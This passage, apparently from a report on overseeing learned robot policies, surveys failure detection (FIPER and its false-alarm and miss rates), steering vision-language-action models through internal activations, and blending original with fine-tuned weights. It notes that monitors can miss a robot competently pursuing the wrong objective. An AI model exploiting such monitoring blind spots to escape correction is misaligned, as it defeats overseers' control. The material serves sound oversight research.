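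FIPER adds up each score over a short period and compares it with a threshold. Setting the thresholds takes 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot, and no failures. Römer and colleagues tested three types of threshold on five tasks, including two with physical robots. These are the results for the two most accurate types:

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs without a false alarm | Average time of alarm |
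|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 91% | 65% | 30% of the time limit |
| Cautious | 72% | 84% | 47% of the time limit |

If 10 of 100 attempts would fail, the sensitive version catches about nine of them but interrupts about 32 that would have succeeded. The cautious version catches about seven and interrupts about 14. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, but the proof doesn't cover the sensitive version. It also applies only to successful runs in familiar conditions and doesn't limit missed failures.

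Earlier monitors used only one kind of sign. STAC checks whether successive predictions of the same future actions agree. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) reports that learned scores, combined with a threshold that changes during the run, gave better results than STAC. In Römer and colleagues' comparison, that paper's score for unfamiliar observations had a balanced accuracy (the average of the first two columns above) of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for STAC and 0.78 for FIPER. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs are hard to apply directly to diffusion policies because denoising involves repeated computation.

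FIPER's tests used only policies trained by imitation, and Römer and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Fine-tuning may make the action score less informative. In the two-action example, three rounds of tilting reduce the entropy from the imitator's 0.50 to about 0.06, whether or not the critic was right. A policy that confidently puts cubes on the left in a familiar room would probably trigger neither sign. Failure detection can help overseers step in when a robot is struggling, but it can easily miss a robot that is competently doing the wrong thing.

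### Steering through internal activity

Changing a network's internal activity while it runs could give operators a new way to control it without retraining. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) introduced this approach for large robot models in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They looked for internal directions associated with words about speed or direction and changed the activity along them, in simulation and on a physical robot arm.

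A unit's meaningful label doesn't guarantee that changing its activity will have the intended effect. Tcheng and Zhu used this method to try to make their robot carry objects higher. They set 20 units associated with "up" to a fixed activity of 10, but the robot carried objects slightly lower on the two target tasks. Success on eight other tasks fell from 96% to 63%. When they doubled the activity to 20, nearly every attempt failed.

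*RoboIRS* starts from results instead of words. For each task, the researchers record up to ten successful and ten failed runs of π₀.₅. They train simple classifiers to tell successful from failing internal activity, pick the most informative place in each layer, and change the activity r there:

r′ = r ± α · (‖r‖/‖v‖) · v

Here v is the direction the classifier uses to separate the two kinds of activity. The strength α ranges from 0.03 to 0.20, so the change is at most a fifth of the activity's size. The change occurs only at the last denoising step.

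Steering raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2% across 15 simulated tasks with altered scenes or object positions, while steering in a random direction gave 44.0%. On a real robot, it raised successes from 12 to 22 in 50 attempts at removing a computer memory module, and from 6 to 16 in 50 attempts at unplugging a USB connector. Steering added about 2 milliseconds to a 134-millisecond computation. Choosing among 16 candidate actions took 1,075 milliseconds and raised success to only 58.6%.

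The researchers chose the sign in the formula by trial, and on six of the 15 simulated tasks that sign pushed the activity toward what the classifier associates with failure. Success on one of these tasks rose from 39% to 90%, so the control is useful but not well understood. It also doesn't transfer reliably. Reusing the same direction on a different version of that task lowered success from 59% without steering to 46%.

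This kind of steering gives operators back an adjustment they can switch off immediately. But it doesn't reveal the trained objective, and it needs examples of success and failure for each task. Reading internal activity can also help trace a fault. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that simple classifiers could still decode the link between instruction and scene over 99% of the time, and concludes that the problem it studied lay later, where the network produces actions.

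### Undoing part of the fine-tuning

Overseers who keep both the original and fine-tuned weights can also blend them:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_tuned

Setting α to 0 restores the original policy, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. This produces a single network that runs at normal speed, unlike mixing the outputs of two policies.

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, tested blending after fine-tuning by imitation. They taught a real robot to wipe a whiteboard, using about 50 demonstrations, and to put plates in a rack, using about 100. Ordinary fine-tuning methods succeeded 70% to 80% of the time in the original setting but only 30% to 50% with new objects, backgrounds or camera positions. Under those new conditions, blended policies reached nearly 80% on the whiteboard and more than 60%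 on the plates. They also did about as well as the original policy on 44 other tasks, so blending recovered general skills that fine-tuning had damaged.

In Tcheng and Zhu's reinforcement-learning experiments, one fine-tuned policy carried objects 65 mm higher than the original policy did, but its success rate on tasks outside its training was only 54%, compared with 96% for the original. Scaling the update to α = 0.60 raised the success rate to 93% and kept 32 mm of the added height.

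How much one can recover depends on the training method. Tcheng and Zhu also trained add-ons by evolutionary search, which tries random changes and keeps the best. They compared 256-parameter updates, scaling each until success on other tasks returned to 90%. The policy-gradient update then kept 56% of its effect on carrying height, and the evolutionary one kept 8%. The experiments used simulation, with one training run per setting, and a robot model that chose actions from a fixed vocabulary instead of denoising them.

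For diffusion models, the nearest evidence comes from image generation. *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance* reports tests of mixing the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models, which requires running both. On a text-drawing task, the original model had 54% accuracy and the fine-tuned one 89%. Changing the mixing weight changes the strength of the objective, but not proportionally. A weight of 0.4 gave 79% accuracy, about 70% of the improvement. Going beyond the fine-tuned model, to a weight of 2.8, raised accuracy to 93% but lowered the predicted beauty score from 5.20 to 5.00.

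Blending weights is even less predictable. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, and fine-tuning raises both from 1 to 3. The output rises from 1 to 9. Averaging the old and new weights makes each weight 2, which gives an output of 4, not the midpoint of 5. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) proves a limit on the performance lost by blending two fine-tuned motion models, but the proof assumes that the rewards vary smoothly and have a single peak in the region around the two models.

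Blending also can't weaken only the unwanted part of an objective. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) calls this kind of regularization indiscriminate. If fine-tuning taught a robot both to grip cups firmly and to hurry past people, a smaller α weakens both habits. An overseer who wants to keep only the firm grip has to fine-tune again with a different reward.
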